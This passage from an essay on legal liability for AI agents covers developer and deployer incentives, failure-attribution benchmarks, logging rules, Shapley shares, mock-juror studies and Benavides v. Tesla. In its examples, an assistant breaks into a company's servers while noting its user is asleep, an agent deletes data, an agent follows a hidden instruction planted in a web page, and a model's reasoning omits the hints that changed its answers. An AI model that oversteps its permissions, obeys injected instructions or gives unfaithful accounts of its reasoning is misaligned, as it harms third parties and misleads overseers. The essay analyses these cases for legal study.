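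Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but the user may then check less. Each party's effort also weakens the other's incentive. If a user who checks catches 80 percent of hallucinations, the developer's incentive to prevent one more is a fifth of what it would be without the checking. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be better only when checking is worth the effort and the technology is good enough to use but not yet good enough to trust. Once it is reliable enough, developer liability is better. We can't use a model of one developer and one user to predict when that change will happen, and different tasks would reach it at different times.

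They also suggest that Microsoft's promise to cover customers' copyright claims can commit the company to investing in prevention. A developer could make a similar promise to cover accidents caused by its agents, which would give buyers a reason to trust its safety work without inspecting it. The standard contracts don't include one.

A buyer may not know which model it is getting. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) examines providers that can send a request to a cheaper model, which may still succeed, without telling the customer. Because customers can usually leave at any time, contracts designed for a fixed period may fail to make the better model more profitable for the provider. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers paying for results instead, such as a set sum for each successful hire. The buyer must then evaluate the results, and accurate evaluation costs money.

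Paying by results works better for hiring than for preventing accidents. If a deployer's yearly chance of a serious accident fell from 20 to 15 percent, the deployer could not detect the improvement from its own record soon enough to be useful. A developer, insurer or outside tester that sees thousands of deployments could detect it.

### One price for every customer, and customers who cannot leave

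Each agency in Tsoy's analysis negotiates its own fee, but in practice a ten-person agency buys at a published price per token. Deployers' liability can still affect the developer, because a developer with a visibly safer model can charge everyone more. But the developer will set its price and safety level based on the customers who might leave, and those may not be the ones whose agents can do the most harm. A uniform price also weakens the effect of a developer's liability on deployers, because a careless deployer pays the same rate as a careful one.

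The effect of having only a small number of model families is harder to assess. Tsoy argues that adding competing developers would lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as switching has some cost. This assumes that deployers know how safe each model is.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, instead let the deployer choose how closely to monitor its supplier. A deployer that would find it expensive to switch suppliers has less use for evidence that the model is unsafe, so it monitors less. The supplier meets whatever documentation standard its customers require but does too little to prevent harm. In an invented example, the chance of harm is 37 percent when switching is very expensive and 27 percent when it is much cheaper, although the ideal level of effort would prevent the harm entirely. Liability tied directly to harm makes the supplier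 do more to prevent it, even if nobody monitors the supplier. Burnat and Davidson treat this kind of liability as a benchmark, because real victims have to prove their cases.

The simplest reason a deployer's liability may not reach the developer is that victims don't sue. If only one victim in ten recovers damages, training that avoids $50,000 of harm saves the deployer $5,000, so it won't agree to pay $30,000 for that training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same point about checking agents' work, which deployers do too little of when they bear only part of the harm. Their share approaches zero when enforcement is lax or the harm is spread thinly over many people. Moving liability to the developer wouldn't help in those cases, because there would be no claims against the developer either.

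Deployers that cannot pay a damages award also have little reason to pay for a safer model, but in their case the choice of defendant does matter. Hay and Spier found that making manufacturers liable for the damages users cannot pay may be desirable.

### Prices and contracts that could settle the question

Tsoy's appendix suggests a test using a law that moves liability from deployers to developers. If prices were already passing the full cost of deployers' liability to developers, fees should rise by about the amount moved, while accident rates and safety spending stay the same. If accidents also fall, prices had not been passing on the full cost.

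The EU's revised product liability rules may provide some evidence after 9 December 2026, though their effect on fees would be hard to isolate. The rules change the legal position of several firms in the chain at once, a developer that improves a hosted model for Europe may improve it everywhere, and fees also change for other reasons.

Researchers would learn more from individual contracts than from published prices. It would help to know what customers pay for a higher cap on damages, a safety warranty or the right to audit the model, and whether a bank pays more for these than a firm whose agent only drafts emails. Burnat and Davidson propose studying customers that change suppliers, and sectors that adopt purchasing requirements at different times. They also propose tracking the gap between the performance a supplier reports and what outsiders can reproduce. To connect this evidence to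 prevention, researchers would need to know what developers spend on safety for particular models before and after contract terms change.

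## Whether each party's share can be proved

A court has to divide the loss from one accident using whatever records survive, whereas researchers can compare prices and accident rates across a whole industry. Any rule that charges firms according to fault, control or causal contribution depends on those records. For an agent, the most important record is the *trace*, which stores its instructions, messages, tool calls and approvals.

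A trace can settle simple disputes. For example, it would show that the travel agency's agent ordered a transfer of $48,000 to pay a $480 invoice. A trace is harder to use when hundreds of steps came before the harm and several of them look slightly wrong.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether software can use the trace of a failed task to identify the component and step responsible. An early benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and step labeled by experts. In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in about 54 percent of runs and the right step in about 14 percent.

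*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark defines the right step as the earliest decisive error in a failed run. To test whether an action was a decisive error, the method replaces it with a correct one, keeps everything before it the same and lets the system continue. If the task now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. This is the lawyers' but-for test applied to software, except that a court would not stop at the earliest cause.

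ReCast ranks the steps in a trace by how likely each is to be the decisive one. A language model reads the trace, and a smaller trained model scores each step using the first model's internal activity. The table shows how often the top-ranked step was the decisive one. Two of the test sets come from TraceElephant, a newer benchmark with fuller traces, and one from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs.

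| Test set | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent system | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One system | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The high score in the last row comes from an easier task. *Who&When Pro* created each failed run by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then inserting an error, so the error's location was known. ReCast had also trained on other runs from the same collection. After a real accident, nobody knows where the error is or whether there was only one. The first four rows are closer to that situation, and in them ReCast's first choice was wrong more than half the time.

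ReCast is more useful when it lists several possible steps. On the Captain-Agent runs, its top five choices included the right step 78 percent of the time. An investigator could read five steps instead of a hundred, though a court would still need a person to explain which of the five mattered. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Luna, so the middle column may already understate what a general-purpose model can do.

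### What a log needs to contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When's runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. To fix this, they built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes every component's inputs, the tool records and the system's design.

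With the whole trace and the correct answer to each task, the best method tested that did not re-run anything named the right component in 66 percent of runs and the right step in 30 percent. Removing the inputs and the description of the system from the trace lowered these figures to 54 and 17 percent. With the full trace but without the correct answers, they were 59 and 26 percent.

The missing inputs could change who pays. Suppose a tool returns a web page containing a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it. If only outputs are logged, the record shows just the agent's strange behavior, which makes the model look responsible. Investigators would need the inputs to see the instruction and which tool delivered it.

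Chen and colleagues also tried re-running systems from a suspicious point with something changed, which raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30 to 33 percent. This is harder after a real accident, because the developer may have updated the model and the websites may have changed.

TraceElephant defines the responsible step differently from Who&When. If a later component was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the missed check. Suppose a model misreads an invoice and Y's checking software lets the error through. Under Who&When's definition the responsible step is the misreading, which points to the model developer, while under TraceElephant's it is the missed check, which points to Y. Both results would be correct under the benchmarks' own definitions, and a court could find both firms careless.

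Experts disagree about which steps caused a failure even when they have the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently labeled 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one illustration, one analyst thinks the agent should have searched the web first, and another thinks starting with code was fine.

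According to In and colleagues, language models score badly at this work largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled models several times, the models produced many of the same candidate causes as the experts, with similar reasons. If they are right, the software is better than the scores in the table suggest, but it can only give a court a list of candidate causes. Choosing among them requires a view of what the agent should have done, and each side in a lawsuit would hire an expert with a different view.

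These tests also differ from a liability case in two ways. First, they examine failed tasks, but an agent can complete its task and still cause harm. If Alice's assistant had broken into Z's servers and then booked her class, a benchmark that checked only the booking would count the run as a success. Second, an "agent" in these tests is usually a role within one system, such as planner or web browser, and several roles may use the same model. Knowing which role failed does not show whether the model's developer or the firm that wrote the role's instructions was at fault.

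### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many traces also contain text that reads like an explanation of the model's actions. For example, before the break-in, the model behind Alice's assistant generated the remark that she was asleep. Such text may not be a reliable statement of motive.

The model's written reasoning is another output of the process that produced the action. Training can make this reasoning useful for reaching good answers without making it a complete account of what influenced them. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint changes the answer and, if so, whether the reasoning mentions it. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Its reasoning could look sensible while leaving out the hint that had changed the answer.

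An explanation that a model writes after the event is even weaker evidence. A model given a record of a deletion and asked to explain it will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause, so what Crane called the PocketOS agent's written confession may not give the real cause. Yao would not rely on researchers' attempts to read a model's internal workings either, because that science is too immature for legal proof.

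The written reasoning is better evidence about the firms. It helps show what information the model had, and it shows what a monitor could have caught. If the assistant's text described a high-impact action that needed consent, and Y's software ignored the text and allowed the action, Z can argue that Y missed an easy chance to stop it. Z can argue this whether or not the text gave the model's real reasons.

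### Scoring each firm's contribution

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose keeping records from which someone could calculate each party's responsibility. *Provenance* here means a history of which component did what, who supplied it and what that party knew. For a party *p*, they define its causal contribution as

*κ* = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm if *p*'s decisions were removed or neutralised)

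Suppose engineers replay Alice's midnight booking 100 times against a copy of Z's servers, and the assistant breaks in 12 times. It never breaks in when Y's software has an approval screen, and it breaks in 4 times with a differently trained model. Y's contribution is then 12 percentage points and the developer's is 8. If nobody else contributed, Y's share is 60 percent and the developer's is 40 percent, or $60,000 and $40,000 of Z's loss.

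The proposal then sets a party's responsibility to zero if that party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. It judges this by what an informed firm in the same position should have anticipated, so a firm cannot avoid responsibility by failing to look for risks. Any responsibility left unassigned goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or a compensation scheme, but did not.

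The formula does not fully determine who pays. If three firms contributed equally and one could not have foreseen the harm, the other two might pay half each, or a third each with the last third left to an institution. The full version of Hu and colleagues' formula also scores each party on dimensions such as standards, regulation and professionalism, and people in each field must choose how much weight each dimension gets. Hu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it opens the value judgements to debate, but the same evidence could lead to different payments under different weights.

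Hu and colleagues describe *κ* as a theoretical anchor that can't be observed directly. In their experiments, they used traces from four benchmarks to train monitors that predict, partway through a run, whether it will fail. The monitors did far better than chance, but they don't measure how much one firm contributed to a failure. Hu and colleagues assign warning signs to parties by judgement. For example, they attribute a badly aimed search query to the developer of a skill, and a detour through an outside search engine to the platform operator.

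The Shapley value measures contributions differently, by averaging what each cause adds over all the orders in which the causes could arrive. Suppose a $90,000 loss required a particular model, tool and workflow together. In each order, the last of the three to arrive completes the harm and is assigned the full $90,000. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each one's average share is $30,000.

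| Order of arrival | Part that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Model, tool, workflow | Workflow |
| Tool, model, workflow | Workflow |
| Model, workflow, tool | Tool |
| Workflow, model, tool | Tool |
| Tool, workflow, model | Model |
| Workflow, tool, model | Model |

The three parts can be added in six orders, and each part completes the harm in two of them, so each gets one third, or $30,000. The *κ* scores are also equal, because removing any part removes the whole harm. The two methods give different results when two tools each leak the same password. Removing either tool then leaves the harm in place, so each has a *κ* of zero but a Shapley share of one half.

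The Shapley shares would still be one third each if the model developer had found the danger in testing and warned everyone, the tool maker had followed its specification, and the workflow's author had ignored the warning. The calculation uses only whether the harm occurs with and without each part, so what a firm knew or should have done doesn't affect the result.

The shares also depend on how the court counts the parts. If a $90,000 loss is split equally among three parts, the model developer owes $30,000. If one firm wrote the workflow, another set its permissions and the harm needed both, there are four parts and the developer owes $22,500. If there are three parts but a single firm supplied both the model and the workflow, that firm owes $60,000 when the court counts components and $45,000 when it counts firms.

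Measuring a party's contribution by removing it also depends on what replaces it. Railway's contribution to the PocketOS deletion is zero if its interface is compared with another that lacked an undo period, because the data would still have been lost, but much larger if it is compared with one that had an undo period. Both comparisons preserve each party's role, as Hu and colleagues want. To choose between them, a court has to decide what Railway should have offered, which is the question of fault that the score was supposed to help answer.

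### Logs, identities and presumptions

Even a modest calculation of each party's share requires a record of actions across the companies involved, and such records are rare. Zheng and colleagues found that when a bridge connects two protocols, each protocol's records can stop at the bridge. Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff showing which agent acted, who built that agent, what instructions it received and what it produced.

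Much of the technology for tracing agents' actions exists. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority of a programme it announced in February 2026. Srinivasan complains that no law requires firms to use any of this technology.

She regards verified identity as the foundation, because even a perfect log can't be traced to a firm if nobody can tell whose agent made the entry. The guesthouse's website, for example, already recorded every hold on its rooms, but not who owned the software that made them. An identity also reveals much less than a log. The main difficulty is that private individuals who run downloaded models at home may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A registry could work like car number plates, which strangers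 can read but only an authority can match to an owner.

Under Yao's proposal, the developer or deployer that controls the recording would have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If its log is missing, selective or self-serving, a court could infer that the full record would have hurt the firm's case, or shift the burden of proof to the firm, as the court did to the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*.

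Without such a penalty, a firm can gain by recording less. Suppose a complete log would show that a firm was 30 percent to blame for a $1,000,000 loss. If the victim can prove nothing without the log, the firm saves $300,000 by not keeping it. But if a firm with no log is liable for the whole loss unless it can show that its share was smaller, it can save $700,000 by keeping the log.

Unlike Yao's rule, Srinivasan's suggested presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent applies even if that developer kept excellent records, though it gives the developer a reason to demand logs from others. Yao's rule is fairer to a developer whose partner lost the evidence. But it can make the firm with the worst records pay instead of the firm with the worst safeguards, so courts should limit it to records that the firm could reasonably have kept. For example, a browser tool that receives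 only isolated clicks cannot log Alice's instructions.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that record-keeping favours rich firms and slows useful products. They answer that mistrust, not paperwork, holds back the use of agents. That may be true of banks and hospitals, but it does not help a volunteer who maintains a free tool and would have to keep the records.

Storage should be a small part of the cost of keeping logs. If a run like Codex's makes 100 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) to the prompt, saving the full prompt at every turn takes about ten million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each turn takes 200,000 tokens, or less than one megabyte. Agreeing on formats, protecting the logs from theft and finding the right entry years later would cost more.

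Privacy is a more serious objection, because the inputs that make a trace useful are also its most sensitive part. A full log of Alice's booking would contain her telephone number, her card details and perhaps the strangers' leaked documents. Deleting the inputs would protect this information, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, removing only the inputs reduced accuracy on steps from 30 to 19 percent.

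Rather than pool everything, each firm could keep its own part of the record and exchange only a job number and a digital fingerprint of each message. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the message, and it changes if anyone alters the message. After an accident, a court could order the firms to produce the messages and use the fingerprints to check them. This would also fit the Model Context Protocol's principle that a tool server should not see the whole conversation. Data could still be stolen from the firm that runs the agent, so the law would need to limit how long that firm keeps it.

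Trade secrets are easier to handle. A log may reveal a firm's standing instructions or its method for choosing tools, but courts can already restrict confidential documents to lawyers and experts. A firm that still refuses to share its logs under those restrictions has a weaker excuse. Before a lawsuit starts, the victim mostly needs to know whom to sue, and the agent's identity can provide that information without revealing how the agent works.

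### What mock jurors did with the software's share

However good the log is, people will still turn it into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how 199 American participants did so. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents:

- a fake kidnapping, in which a scammer cloned a voice from the victim's videos;
- a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems;
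- a manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system;
- the loss of business files on a shared server.

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise the percentages while a calculator showed how the amounts changed.

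About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one accident. The AI received some fault in 25 percent of all judgements, and more often in the two accidents where the deployer had also contributed. One participant gave the software 65 percent of the fault for the lost files and none to the company behind it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Three participants who began with identical answers about the manuscript show what could happen next.

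| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Second participant, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| Third participant, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

The first participant moved all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third cut the deployer's share and put more on the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first participant's answer and $75,000 under the third's.

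How often blame "leaked" to the victim or the user depends on which of these answers counts as neutral. If the neutral answer is for the deployer to absorb everything, the second and third participants both leaked blame, as did 73 percent of the judgements that had blamed the AI. If the neutral answer is to scale up in proportion, only the third participant leaked blame, and the share of judgements that did so is 27 percent.

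The higher figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should be fully responsible for the software, which is the point in dispute over deployer liability. The lower figure, 26 of 389 judgements, is better evidence that removing the AI changed how people saw the others. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered the first question twice, so some people may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts.

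The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to reach a result they like. Some American rules have sharp thresholds. Under one, a victim who is 49 percent at fault recovers 51 percent of the loss, but a victim who is 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues expected participants to shift their percentages across such thresholds to help the victim.

Few judgements crossed the threshold, with 10 of 258 doing so among participants who had learned about it and 3 of 131 among those who had not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Combining them increased findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

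The few participants who crossed a threshold rarely admitted why. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent, the level at which it could owe the full damages, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had promised the data would be safe, though the scenario contained no such promise. Another cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

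Real juries may be more willing than the experiment's participants to adjust shares of fault so that victims can still be compensated. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's 2012 comparison of verdicts, in which juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in places where doing so would bar compensation. That comparison cannot establish cause, but the experiment is also limited because its participants worked alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to persuade them.

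Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. If jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from a careless deployer. The rule would not help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. The rule would also apply to users, so if a jury found Alice 5 percent at fault for a badly worded instruction, Z could demand the whole $100,000 from her, although Z would usually prefer to sue Y.

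The study treats developer and deployer as one party, so it provides no evidence about how jurors would divide fault between the firm that trained a model and the firm that deployed it. It also did not include a tool provider. Nguyen and colleagues reason that developers and deployers are both likely to be companies, which can settle their shares by contract. This is a fair assumption for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a poor one for a ten-person agency that buys on standard terms.

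### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

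In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That left 67 percent for the driver. The sums against Tesla were:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, meant to punish and deter | $200 million |
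| Total | About $243 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, or 33 percent of about $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla was liable only for its share. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the full amount from Tesla.

The verdict shows that jurors can assign a percentage of responsibility to a machine's maker without a formula, and how far that percentage can be from a causal score. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in Tesla's system, the Shapley value would assign half to each. The jury assigned McGee twice as much as Tesla, presumably because it thought he had behaved worse. More than four fifths of what Tesla must pay is punitive damages, which are not a share of the victims' loss.

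An agent chain would be harder to judge. Tesla made the car and supplied its driving system, so the jurors did not have to divide fault among a model developer, a system provider and a tool maker. They could also compare the human driver's conduct with their own.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, the Chamber (a business lobby) and its allies filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in cars, and to the size of the punitive award.

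Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court does neither, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the company would owe about $170 million in total, and its share of the fault would still be 33 percent.
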